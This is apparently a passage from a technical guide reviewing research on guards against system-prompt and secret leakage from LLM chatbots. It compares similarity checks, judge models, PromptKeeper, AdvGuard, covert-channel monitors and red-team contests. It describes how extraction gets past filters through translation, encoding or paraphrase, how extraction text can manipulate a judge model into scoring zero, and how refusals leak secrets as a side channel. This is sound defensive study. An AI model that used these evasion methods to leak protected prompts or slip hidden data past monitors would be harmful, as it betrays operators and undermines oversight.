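An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The guard computes one vector for the protected text and one for the reply, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the shop's refund rule had the vector (4, 3), a paraphrase at (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a sentence about parcel tracking at (4, −3) would score 7/25, or 0.28.

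In practice, the gap between leaks and harmless text can be much narrower. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) sent extraction queries to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and measured the cosine similarity between its replies and the system prompt, scaled from −100 to 100. The replies averaged 91.0. When the model had no system prompt to leak, its replies to the same queries still averaged 73.2.

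Scores also depend on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues used a different one and got average scores between 0.61 and 0.75 for four kinds of attack on an undefended model. A score of 0.73 can therefore indicate a serious leak under one embedding model and no leak under another, so a developer has to set the threshold by scoring real replies.

A high similarity score shows that two texts are about the same thing, which is not always a leak. If a customer asks about refunds, a proper answer will be close in meaning to the refund rule. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested their defence, the trained addition to the prompt described earlier. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B leaked little with it, but their replies still scored 0.41 and 0.39, compared with 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two models tended to explain why they were refusing, and the explanations resembled the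 instructions.

Translation causes the opposite error, a missed leak. Jiang and colleagues tested a guard that used a simple embedding model trained mainly on English. The guard would let through a French version of an English system prompt because its vector was far from the original's. On Mistral-7B, attacks against this guard still had an average similarity score of 80.2, compared with 73.5 when there was no prompt to leak. A better embedding model might narrow that gap, but Jiang and colleagues doubt that any similarity score reliably measures leakage.

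Vigil, one of the open-source tools that Gakh and Bahsi tested, compares the reply with the user's message, not with the secret. Its designers assumed that the two would differ more in an attack than in an ordinary exchange. But harmless exchanges scored anywhere from 0 to 1, and Gakh and Bahsi found no usable threshold.

### Having a second model judge

A language model can recognise a protected refund rule in a French reply and distinguish it from an ordinary answer about refunds. It must be given the protected text as well as the reply, because otherwise it can only guess from whether the reply sounds like instructions. It must also be told what the chatbot may disclose, such as the returns policy, and, for customer data, who is asking.

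Yang and colleagues used such a judge to score leaks in their experiments. They gave GPT-4.1 the system prompt and the reply, described the reply as a guess at the prompt, and asked for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. They made this comparison afterwards, but an operator could make it before sending each reply.

Published error rates for a judge in a working guard come mostly from a harder task. Rebuff, the other tool that Gakh and Bahsi tested for canary checks, has a judge that sees only the user's message and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. On their 11,000 extraction prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, the results depended heavily on the model and the threshold:

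| Judge | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Rebuff's default | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Tuned by the researchers | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | Rebuff's default | 63.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Tuned by the researchers | 86.8% | 2.1% |

Rebuff's instructions to the judge include the default threshold, yet GPT-4o scored many attacks below it. The tuned figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the test. GPT-4o missed plain requests more often than elaborate attacks, perhaps because plain requests look less like attacks.

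The text that a judge reads can also manipulate it. Some extraction prompts affected GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge just as they affected the chatbot, so it replied with a phrase the attacker had requested, or with its own instructions, instead of a score. Rebuff's software then failed with an error. A guard should treat anything other than a valid score as an alarm, and should never pass the judge's output to the user, because a judge that has the system prompt can leak it too.

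Gakh and Bahsi then showed that an attacker could do this deliberately. They added text to an extraction prompt that made the judge return a score of zero, and the prompt still extracted the chatbot's instructions. This worked on both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They blame the way Rebuff inserts untrusted text into the judge's prompt, and argue that a stronger model would not fix the problem. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the researchers tried the attack by hand without reporting a success rate, so it is hard to say how often the attack would work now. A judge that reads only replies is harder to manipulate, because the attacker must first get the chatbot to write the manipulative text.

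A judge also adds a model call to every reply, and its verdict on the same text can vary. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) describes a method for telling from an application's replies whether someone has copied its system prompt. The method uses embeddings instead of a judge because they cost less and give the same result each time. The paper did not test a judge, so it provides little evidence about which is more accurate.

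### PromptKeeper's probability test

PromptKeeper, by Jiang and colleagues, detects leaks from the probabilities of the tokens in a reply, without comparing the reply with the secret. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. The tokens it chooses usually have higher probabilities when it copies or translates text from its context than when it composes a fresh answer.

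It summarises a reply of $n$ tokens by its mean log-likelihood:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(r_i \mid p, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's query and $r_i$ is the reply's $i$-th token. The closer $M$ is to zero, the more predictable the reply was. An $M$ of −0.4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its chosen tokens was about 67%, and −0.8 means it was about 45%.

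The developer prepares the test once for each system prompt:

1. Generate harmless replies without the system prompt, by asking the model for examples of questions it could help with. Calculate $M$ for each reply and fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the values.
2. Put the system prompt back, generate replies that leak it in various languages, and fit a second curve to their values of $M$.

When the model later answers a user, the guard calculates $M$ for the reply and divides the height of the leak curve at that point by the height of the harmless curve:

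$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{leak}}(M)}{g_{\text{harmless}}(M)}$$

A high ratio means that the reply looks more like the sample leaks than the sample harmless replies. The guard sends the reply if $\Lambda$ is below a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff by choosing a tolerance, $\alpha$, the share of leaks that may pass. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 0.05, so if real leaks resemble the sample ones, the test should miss 5% of them.

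The paper's terms are easy to misread. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which it keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough, and a false positive means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true. Most detectors start from the assumption that nothing is wrong. PromptKeeper's null hypothesis is that the reply leaks, which reverses the usual meanings:

| What happens | Term under PromptKeeper's test | Usual term |
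|---|---|---|
| A leak passes as harmless | False positive | Missed leak, or false negative |
| The guard flags a harmless reply | False negative | False alarm, or false positive |

The paper is not entirely consistent, because a footnote calls a detected leak a "true positive". Yang and colleagues use the terms in the usual way when they discuss PromptKeeper, so the two papers mean opposite things by "false positive".

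### A worked example

Suppose the shop's developer fits both curves and finds that leaks average −0.4 and harmless replies −0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the guard flags any reply with $M$ above about −0.56, the point where the ratio is about 4.1.

A reply with an $M$ of −0.5 is one standard deviation from the average leak and three from the average harmless reply. Its ratio is about 55, so the guard flags it. A reply at −0.7 has a ratio of about 0.02, so the guard sends it. A reply at −0.6 is equally far from both averages, so its ratio is 1. The guard sends this reply too, because fewer than 5% of the sample leaks scored that low.

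The rate of false alarms depends on how much harmless replies vary. The developer's samples were all answers to one kind of question, whereas real customers ask about everything from lost parcels to gift ideas. Suppose that real harmless replies also average −0.8 but have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the developer keeps the original curves, the guard will make many more false alarms:

| Tolerance $\alpha$ (leaks missed) | False alarms if real replies vary like the samples | False alarms if they vary three times as much |
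|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 29% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 15% |

Neither raising the tolerance nor refitting the harmless curve to the wider spread does much to solve this. Refitting reduces false alarms at a 5% tolerance only from 22% to 21%, and it also causes the test to miss some leaks. When two bell curves have different widths, the wider one is higher at both extremes, so the refitted test would classify any reply scoring above about −0.13 as harmless. A model copying its instructions with near certainty might score −0.02, and the guard would let the copy through.

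The test adds almost no delay because the model already produces the probabilities, and a guard can repeat it as a reply streams. But the guard needs the probability of every token, which commercial services often don't provide. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most likely candidates at each step. The test also needs new curves whenever the system prompt changes. If prompts are built from a few templates, the developer can prepare curves for each template in advance. For applications that add different documents or customer records to the prompt each time, Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with a smaller model, but they haven't tested this.

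### How well PromptKeeper works

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper against two kinds of attack on three collections of system prompts, including 79 real ones from the GPT Store. In direct extraction, they sent 16 different queries asking for the prompt, six of which requested a translation. In the other attack, they asked ordinary questions, such as what the chatbot could be used for, and had a specially trained model reconstruct the prompt from 64 short answers.

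The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the real GPT Store prompts when the chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Defence | Direct extraction | Reconstruction from ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| A second model rewrites suspicious queries | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Protective line in the system prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding similarity check on replies | 78.7 | 89.1 |
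| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt to leak | 73.2 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper scored as well against direct extraction as a model with no system prompt. It replaces a flagged reply with one the model writes without the real prompt, so these scores measure detection and replacement together. It was the only defence that did much against the reconstruction attack, in which no single answer has to contain a recognisable piece of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues report that its answers stayed faithful to the system prompt and that, by GPT-4's ratings, it balanced protection and usefulness better than the alternatives.

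The queries in the direct extraction test favoured PromptKeeper because they resembled those the researchers had used to generate sample leaks. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested PromptKeeper more broadly on their benchmark, LeakBench, which has 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries for each model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. The attacks came from online communities, earlier research and automated searches for effective wording.

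Each cell in the next table gives the leakage score (lower is better), then the quality of ordinary answers (higher is better). GPT-4.1 scored both from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's wording | 5.37–6.08 / 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 / 7.13–7.59 | 5.25–6.39 / 6.00–7.09 |
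| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| Yang and colleagues' own defence | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written system prompt with numbers that have a similar effect on the model, rather than detecting leaks. This leaves no text to copy but loses some of the prompt's effect. Yang and colleagues' defence has the best balance in the table, on a benchmark they built themselves.

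Surprisingly, PromptKeeper leaked about as much here as the prompt-wording defences on Llama-3.1-8B and gave worse answers, although Jiang and colleagues had found it as good as having no prompt on that model. On the other two models it reduced leakage substantially, but answer quality fell even further.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to variation among harmless replies, as in the worked example. PromptKeeper assumes that harmless replies have similar mean log-likelihoods, but the ordinary queries in LeakBench were open-ended and the replies varied widely. The guard therefore flagged many harmless replies and replaced them with answers that ignored the system prompt. Each replacement lowered the quality score, which measures how well answers follow that prompt.

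That doesn't explain why so much still leaked on Llama-3.1-8B, and Yang and colleagues offer no explanation. The tolerance limits how many leaks are missed only if real leaks resemble the samples, and LeakBench's more varied attacks may have produced leaks unlike them. A blind spot for near-certain copies could also have contributed, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* found no sign of one in a test on four other small models. With PromptKeeper in place, two automated attacks recovered the whole prompt word for word at most 3% of the time, compared with 74% to 98% without a defence. That test did not measure PromptKeeper's effect on ordinary answers.

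The scores from the two main tests are not directly comparable, because one is a cosine similarity and the other is a model's rating. Both tests used open models of seven or eight billion parameters, so neither shows how PromptKeeper would perform on a large current model. A developer with access to token probabilities can check this with little effort by calculating $M$ for a few hundred real harmless replies and a few dozen deliberate extractions. If the two sets of values overlap much, the test will not work well for that application at any tolerance.

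### Extraction spread over many queries

An attacker may ask for the system prompt's first rule in one message, its exact wording in another and an example in a third. Each message can look like an ordinary follow-up, and each reply may reveal too little to trigger a guard. AdvGuard, the system presented in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looks for a pattern across the conversation. It reads only the user's queries, not the replies or the system prompt, so it detects attempts but cannot determine whether anything leaked.

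AdvGuard starts with the single-query classifier described earlier, which blocks the most obvious requests. It then handles the remaining queries in three steps:

1. It computes an embedding for each query and links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from 10,000 harmless queries.
2. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked queries. A standard statistical test for outliers then picks out any group whose total is unusually high.
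3. A small neural network examines how the queries in that group link to each other and classifies the group as extraction or ordinary use. If the result is extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The neural network is there because harmless work can also produce long chains of similar queries, such as repeated requests to revise a letter. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the network cut the false positive rate from 6.7% to 3.2% without missing any more attacks.

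The researchers mixed attack queries with harmless ones, usually one attack for every nine harmless queries, and compared AdvGuard with two detectors that judge each query separately. The attacks came from four automated or published methods.

| Harmless queries in the mix | AdvGuard's recall | AdvGuard's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions and tasks, from five data sets | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
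| Conversations, from three data sets | 100% | 1.3–3.4% |
| The same conversations, with all four attack methods mixed together | 98.0–99.1% | 0.1–3.4% |

AdvGuard's largest gain was against LeakAgent, an attack program that learns by trial and error which queries work. The other two detectors caught about 35% and 71% of its queries among the single questions and tasks, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. In another test on the conversations, AdvGuard's single-query classifier caught 69% of attacks by itself and 100% with the grouping step.

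The researchers also ran AdvGuard live against LeakAgent and PLeak, a program that searches for effective extraction queries, so that both could adapt to its refusals. The two attacks recovered the whole prompt word for word between 1% and 9% of the time. That is slightly worse than PromptKeeper's result in the same test, but AdvGuard doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. It took an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

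AdvGuard would probably perform worse in real use than these error rates suggest. Attack programs send long series of closely related queries, which are easy to group, and a person might vary them more. Attacks are also likely to be much rarer in real traffic than one query in ten. On the WildChat mix with all four attack methods, AdvGuard's recall was 98% and its false positive rate 3.4%, so about three-quarters of the queries it flagged were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack in a thousand queries, about 3% of flagged queries would be attacks.

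AdvGuard also waits until a group contains 30 queries before it applies the outlier test, and it depends on the single-query classifier until then. Many applications in Yang and colleagues' survey, however, leaked in response to a single published query, and Jiang and colleagues' reconstruction attack needs only four ordinary questions to collect its 64 answers. AdvGuard follows one session at a time, so it can't connect queries from different accounts. Its tests used only English. Like any check on the user's queries, it also misses instructions hidden in a document or tool result.

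## Leaks in altered form: translation, encoding and paraphrase

Matching compares characters or words, so it can detect a leak only if enough of them remain in the output. In French, the shop's refund rule might read "Ne proposez jamais de remboursement de plus de cinquante livres sans consulter un responsable." This shares no run of words with the English rule, so its containment is zero, but a French-speaking customer learns the whole rule. A thorough paraphrase or an encoding has the same effect. An encoding rewrites text in other symbols by a fixed rule, as email software does with attachments. A translated leak can occur without anyone trying to evade the guard, because a model usually answers a French question in French.

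Translation and paraphrase matter more for instructions and documents than for credentials. A random key can't be paraphrased, and a model that translates the sentence around it will normally copy the key unchanged. Keys are seldom encoded by accident, so an encoded key in a reply suggests that the encoding was deliberate.

### The same filter on stronger models

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared any five consecutive words with the system prompt. They counted an extraction as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order. The filter reduced the share of prompts extracted by requests for an exact copy from 86–94% to zero on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

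The researchers then had three other models alter their output in ways an attacker could reverse. The table gives averages over three collections of prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Exact copy, no filter | Altered output, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat | 70 billion | 95.2% | 72.3% |

On the largest model, the rate ranged from 68% to 80% depending on the collection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trend to the models' skill at altering the text, since a model that garbles its output leaks nothing usable. The three models were also trained differently, so size may not fully explain the trend. Most of the successes came from the easier of the two alterations they tried, because none of the models could reliably do the harder one.

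They also extracted translated prompts from commercial chatbots. On Bing Chat, a request in Japanese worked where the same request in English failed, probably because a filter was blocking exact copies. The prompt extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet closely matched a published version, apart from three missing sentences and an extra one, which may reflect an update.

These models are now old. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, repeated the filter test on small versions of newer OpenAI models. They used 59 published extraction requests, first as written and then asking for the answer in another language. A language-model judge counted a success if the reply preserved the prompt's meaning. These are the results for 30 prompts written in the style of real applications:

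| Requests | Filter | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| As written | Five-word | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Another language | None | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| Another language | Five-word | 32% | 48% | 11% |

The filter stopped 57% to 95% of the successful extractions when the requests were left unchanged, but only 9% to 35% when they asked for a reply in another language. A second set of 30 prompts showed the same pattern. These figures are based on average success rates for a single request. Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates because they usually made 105 requests per prompt and kept the most promising result.

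GPT-5-mini's 18% matters because most of those requests did not ask for a translation. With no defence, 2% of the attempts on this model recovered 90% of the prompt's words in order, while the judge counted 42% as leaks. For GPT-4.1-mini the two figures were close, at 61% and 59%. GPT-5-mini's leaks were apparently mostly paraphrases. The judge may have counted too many responses as leaks, and this is only one model, but if other recent models behave the same way, exact matching will miss many leaks that nobody tried to disguise.

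Jawad and Brunel's own defence adds a protective passage, refined by an automated search, to the end of the system prompt. It kept the attack success rate between 3% and 9% on these prompts, whatever language the request asked for. Protective wording acts before the model writes anything, so it doesn't depend on the form of the leak. But the attacks in this test were fixed in advance, and other tests have found protective wording much weaker against an attacker who adapts.

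### Whether any filter can catch every altered leak

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter which judges outputs by their meaning can never be complete. Applied to leaks, the argument has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes.
2. The recipient may know how to reverse it, and the filter has no way to find out.
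3. The filter can't distinguish the transformed secret from harmless text.

The proof derives the third premise from a fact about sets. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" could therefore be the shop's database key in disguise. If a filter has to block everything that a recipient might be able to turn back into a secret, it has to block that sentence too. Writing $\Sigma^n$ for all texts of up to $n$ tokens and $P$ for the texts the filter permits, the theorem is

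$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\}$$

which means that a consistent filter must permit either nothing or everything.

The first premise was doubtful in 2023, when Alpaca could not perform even simple alterations. It is more plausible for current models, especially those that can run code. But the theorem also assumes that the model will comply, and Jawad and Brunel's results show that models often refuse to translate their prompts even when they are able to.

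The second premise holds for an attacker who chose the transformation, and for anyone who can read the language of a translation. It is less likely to hold for a customer who receives an encoded passage by accident.

The third premise is the weakest in practice. The theorem requires only that some transformation exists that makes the key look like a delivery notice. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't choose that transformation in advance, and most simple ones would produce text that looks nothing like a customer service message. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to a guard that reads the user's request as well as the output. The user may have described the transformation in that request.

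Their second argument applies to every output filter. Even if a filter permits only two replies, the choice between them can carry one bit of information. An attacker could then recover a secret over many conversations, provided that the model cooperated and made no mistakes. The filter can slow this leak but not prevent it. For example, a random 128-bit key would take at least 128 replies to recover.

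Neither argument shows how many real attempts a filter will catch. Deciding what an arbitrary program will do is also impossible in general, yet antivirus software stops a great deal of malware. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detection can make attacks harder, but conclude that operators should add ordinary security measures, such as access controls, instead of relying on better classifiers. The lack of a guarantee matters most for credentials, because a single leak is enough to compromise them.

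### Normalising, decoding and refusing

A guard can undo the simplest alterations before it searches. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and identical-looking letters from different alphabets. Normalisation removes the invisible characters and converts lookalikes to a single form, so texts that look the same also match.

The guard should usually normalise a copy of the reply and search that, because changing the reply itself can damage it. For example, Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters, and the emoji for the flag of Scotland contains several invisible characters. The developer of an application that serves only English text can safely remove more of them.

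Decoding extends the search to common formats such as base64, which represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. The guard looks for passages that could be in such a format, decodes them and searches the result. Searching for encoded copies of the secret instead is less reliable because the encoded form can change with the text around it. A passage may also be encoded more than once, so the guard needs to repeat the process up to a fixed limit.

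The guard can block any passage it still can't read. This suits the shop's chatbot, which rarely needs to write long strings of random-looking characters other than order and tracking numbers. In a coding assistant, the rule would block ordinary output such as hashes and encoded files.

These steps don't catch translated leaks, because a translation is readable text. The shop could block replies in languages it doesn't support, or translate each reply into English and compare its meaning with the protected text. Comparing runs of words would work less well, because translating text into French and back seldom restores the original wording. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that translated replies first.

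### Allowing only fixed answers

A stricter approach is to let the model choose from approved replies instead of writing its own. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates with blanks, such as "Your order [number] will arrive on [date]". The model, or a separate classifier, picks the template, and the developer can check every template in advance.

If the model fills in the blanks, it can put a secret in one. The shop's application should therefore look up the order number and date itself, using the logged-in customer's account.

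Templates also limit how much the model can reveal through its choices. With 50 templates, each choice carries at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 23 replies. An attacker would also need the model to choose templates according to the key, which the classifier might not do. But the chatbot can answer only the questions its developer anticipated, so this design works well for parcel tracking but not for open-ended advice about gifts.

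### Monitoring for hidden data

An agent may also send an ordinary-looking message that contains hidden data. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not intended to carry it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks messages to permitted destinations for such channels. The monitor is designed for cases where an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send.

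The monitor first normalises every outgoing text, then looks for credentials and passages dense enough to hold hidden data. It can also standardise spacing and word choice, and control when messages leave. Each destination has a budget in bits that refills at a fixed rate. A 40-character passage in base64 can carry up to 240 bits, so the monitor deducts that much from the budget, and it can delay or block messages once the budget runs out. At a refill rate of 10 bits an hour, a 128-bit key would take almost 13 hours to leak once the initial budget was used up.

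To measure what still gets through, Metere hides random bits in messages, runs them through the monitor and has a receiving program try to read them. The measure is the mutual information between the hidden bit $X$ and the bit the receiver reads, $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of the hidden bit, which is 1 because the bit is random, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left after the receiver reads $Y$. The result is 1 if the receiver reads every bit correctly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. A receiver that is right 75% of the time gets only about 0.19 bits of information per bit sent.

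Each text channel had 20 trials under two settings. By default, only the stages that Metere considers harmless to ordinary messages make changes, and the others record what they find.

| Where the data was hidden | Default setting | All stages active |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible or lookalike characters, order of data fields | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Spacing, punctuation, word choice, encoded passages | Detected, but still readable | Destroyed |
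| Timing of messages | Not applicable | Destroyed |

For pictures and sound, the monitor lets a file through unchanged if a trusted program has signed it, and slightly alters all other files to destroy hidden data. This worked on most of the channels tested. The overall brightness of a picture could still carry up to three bits, because closing that channel completely would ruin the picture.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor, and wrote the 15 hiding programs used in the tests. A score of zero therefore applies only to those programs, not to other methods an attacker might invent. The tests also contained no ordinary messages, so they don't measure how often the active stages would spoil a table or a block of code. Controlling the timing of messages slows the agent down, and Metere acknowledges that the agent can still convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

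A monitor of this kind complements a search for secrets but can't replace it. A French translation of the refund rule contains no hidden data, so a check for hidden data wouldn't stop it. The screenshots in the PixelLeak case showed customer records openly, and slightly altering the colours would have left them legible.

### Public contests with a guarded secret

Contests show how defences perform against many attackers who can learn from each failed attempt. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held for a machine-learning security conference. Teams protected a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. They could add protective wording, a Python filter and a second filter that used a language model.

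The organisers tested whether each defended model still answered ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences. Attackers could practise without limit on copies with different secrets before trying to extract the real ones, and had ten guesses at each real secret. They broke all 44 defences at least once.

There were 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, and the team extracted the secret in 610 of them (51%). The success rate per conversation was much lower, at 4% (5,461 of 137,063), because teams made many attempts on the same defence, averaging about 116 conversations per pairing.

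The three winning defences all put decoy secrets in the prompt and used Python filters to look for altered copies of the real secret. One also searched for it in several standard encodings. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attackers could still evade filtering, even though the defenders knew exactly which short string to protect. They expect larger or less clearly defined secrets, such as other customers' data, to be even harder to filter.

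*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied a public game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The study covered 279,675 prompts that 15,448 players submitted to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in October and November 2024. Different levels protected the password with protective wording, a check for certain strings in the request or reply, and a language-model judge. The hardest level combined all three.

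The hardest level combined types of defence that players had already beaten separately. Of those who played it, between 2.9% and 6.4% won, depending on the chatbot's task. The combination helped because the defences caught different attacks. When the researchers resubmitted the last prompt from each session to each of the three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three.

The combined defence did much better than the average defence in the SaTML contest, but attackers also put less effort into breaking it. Gandalf players submitted about eight prompts per level on average and could give up whenever they liked, while the SaTML teams were competing for prizes and had time to study each defence. Both contests protected only a short secret and used models that are now old.

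### Testing a guard before trusting it

A test can miss altered leaks for the same reason a guard does. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker to test nine ways of protecting three secrets in a system prompt. In each round, a language model wrote ten attacks, and a program scored the replies. The next round built on the highest-scoring attacks.

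An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had a perfect record. The researchers ran it three times by itself and three times combined with other defences, with 5,000 attacks in each run, and recorded no leaks. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, though six such runs would make 30,000.)

The program that scored the replies also used exact matching, looking for the secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words from the prompt. The filter had already blocked nearly everything that could score. A translated or encoded secret would have scored zero, and the attacker learned from the same scores, so it was not rewarded for developing altered leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss altered output. Their result is good evidence that exact matching keeps stopping exact copies under long attack, but it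 provides little evidence about altered leaks, which such matching was always likely to miss.

The contests avoided this problem by asking attackers to submit the secret. If the attacker knows the secret, it has leaked, whatever form the model's reply took. A developer can run the same test with a dummy key. For instructions or documents, a reviewer who understands the language of the reply can judge how much of the original the attacker recovered.

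Short tests can also miss weaknesses. One of Deep and colleagues' defences placed security rules at both ends of the prompt. After 25 rounds, its worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure, but by round 277 the attacker had reached 0.95. The other four defences that relied on protective wording or input checks alone broke between rounds 39 and 247. Deep and colleagues advise against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, though two of their defences would have passed even a 200-round test.

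A large number of attacks can also give false confidence, because attacks within a run build on each other and so are not independent. If each of the six runs counts as one attacker, zero successes in six is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 39%. More runs with different attackers would narrow this range faster than more attacks in the same run. Pfister and colleagues therefore measure security by the share of attackers who never succeed, not the share of messages blocked.

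The test should allow long conversations. In the SaTML contest, attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful conversations and in about 6% of unsuccessful ones. Deep and colleagues tested only single messages.

Testers should also know how the guard works. Otherwise, the developer learns only how well it performs until somebody figures out its design. The most successful SaTML teams worked out for themselves how the defences operated, and some used them to check their guesses, because the model's response could change when the output contained the real secret.

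The results apply only to the model the developer tested. Zhang and colleagues' filter was nearly perfect on Alpaca because Alpaca was bad at altering its output, so switching to a more capable model can make the same filter less effective.

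## What to do when the guard finds a match

When a guard finds a match, it can record the event, change or stop the output, or trigger action outside the conversation, such as cancelling a key. The table compares seven responses. "Delay" is how much longer the user waits for a reply.

| Response | Delay | Effect on an innocent user | What an attacker learns | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
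| Log only | None | None | The secret, if the match is real | Trying out a new rule |
| Alert a person | None, or minutes to hours if the output waits for a decision | None, or a long wait | The secret, or only that something is holding the output | Actions that can wait, such as publishing a file |
| Redact the matched text | Almost none | A gap in the answer | Where the match was, and often what kind of data it was | Values with clear edges, such as card numbers |
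| Block the reply | Almost none | No answer | That the reply matched | Long random keys |
| Regenerate the reply without the secret | The time to write a second reply | An answer that may ignore the operator's instructions | Little, if the new reply looks ordinary | Instructions and secrets that are easy to guess |
| End the session | None | A lost conversation | That the guard reacted | Repeated matches |
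| Revoke the credential | None | Features that use the credential stop until a new one is in place | That the credential was real | Any working credential that may have leaked |

An operator can combine these, for instance by blocking a reply at once and revoking the key a few minutes later.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers three of the responses, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. It can block the text and send a preset message, mask personal data with a tag such as {NAME}, or leave the text unchanged and report the match to the application. AWS suggests the last option for checking whether a guard works as expected. This option gives no protection, so a developer should try new rules on test conversations or behind an older rule that still blocks.

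Redaction works badly on prose. In the earlier example, the model copied the shop's refund rule but wrote "50" for "fifty", and every word except "50" still belonged to a matching run of five words. A guard that removed only the matching runs would still send the customer the number, which is the part worth hiding.

Ending the session does little to stop an attacker who can open another one, as the teams in the SaTML contest routinely did. It does more harm to innocent users whose replies are wrongly flagged. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently of each other, ending the session at the first match would cut off 18% of harmless ten-reply conversations, while waiting for a second match would cut off 1.6%. The real figure for two matches would probably be higher, because a user who stays on one topic may set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

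### When a refusal confirms a guess

Operators usually block harmful content with a stock refusal, and it rarely matters if the user can tell that the filter reacted. But when the filter protects a secret, its reaction can reveal it. Jiang and colleagues call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a system's behavior rather than the content of its output.

The researchers demonstrated this side channel on an assistant for drafting emails, whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. They changed PromptKeeper to return an empty reply whenever its statistical test detected a leak. Asking for the limit directly would normally produce an empty reply. But when the researchers had the assistant state various guesses, it returned nothing for guesses near 100 and repeated the others. This happened at every tolerance they tried. Someone who knew only that the limit was between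 20 and 200 would need at most 181 guesses to find roughly where it was. The demonstration used a single prompt, so it shows that the side channel exists but not how often it would work against real applications.

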